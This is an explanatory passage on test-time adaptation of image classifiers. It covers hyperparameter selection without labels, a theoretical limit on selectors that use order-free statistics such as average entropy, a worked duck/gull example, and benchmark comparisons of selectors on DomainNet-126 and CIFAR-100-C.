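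*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compares several ways of choosing settings without a fully labelled test set. Most worked reasonably well in most conditions, but the only ones that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test images or the original training data. Only one adaptation method was robust to the choice of settings. It returns to the source weights at every step, so neither errors nor improvements accumulate.

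These findings are a reason to doubt gains that rely on settings chosen for each dataset. That doubt applies less to Nielen and colleagues' medical results, because they used the same default for reweighting throughout. But they also ran every competing method at its defaults, which can make a method look worse than it would in practice. SAR probably reset during these tests, and a hospital with a few dozen labelled images could have noticed that it was doing nothing and changed the limit.

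#### When the evidence can't settle the choice

Better selection rules may not be enough. Jhawar and Wang consider two deployments that look identical in the available evidence, such as average entropy, but adapting the model is best in the first and leaving it alone is best in the second. Any selector that relies on this evidence must adapt with the same probability q in both. It is right with probability q in the first and 1 − q in the second, so if the two deployments are equally likely, it is right at most half the time.

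Their theoretical example has the same form as the earlier one, with ducks centred on +2, gulls on −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Adaptation here means moving the boundary from 0 to the average position of the test pictures. If that average is 0.6 because fog has moved both clusters to the right by 0.6, moving the boundary lowers the error from 4.3% to 2.3%. If it is 0.6 because 65% of the pictures show ducks, and the clusters haven't moved, the same move raises the error from 2.3% to 5.4%.

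The average alone can't distinguish these cases, though a full plot of the positions could. A small batch adds uncertainty because its average varies by chance. With equally common classes at ±μ, a standard deviation of σ and n pictures, moving the boundary helps only if the true shift is larger than about

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

which is 0.28 for 64 pictures in this example. Below that, leaving the boundary at 0 gives fewer errors.

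Jhawar and Wang found the same ambiguity in real streams. They presented the same images twice, once in random order and once with related images close together. On DomainNet-126, the best option changed in 33 of 36 such pairs, and on CIFAR-100-C in 157 of 270. Statistics that ignore order, such as the average entropy of the whole stream, are the same for both versions, so they can't reveal the change.

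A version of MORPHEUS, an existing selector, picks a method from the entropy of the source model's predictions. On DomainNet-126, its choices had an error 4.9 points above that of the best option on average, compared with 1.9 points for never adapting. A selector that used 11 measures of how the source model's predictions changed along the stream came within 0.03 points of the best option.

That selector had learned from other deployments with known error rates, so it still needed labels earlier. Its advantage also depended on the kind of stream. When Jhawar and Wang randomized the deployments on CIFAR-100-C, a selector that tracked changes along the stream trailed the best option by 0.34 points, compared with 0.21 for a version of MORPHEUS that uses feature geometry instead of entropy.
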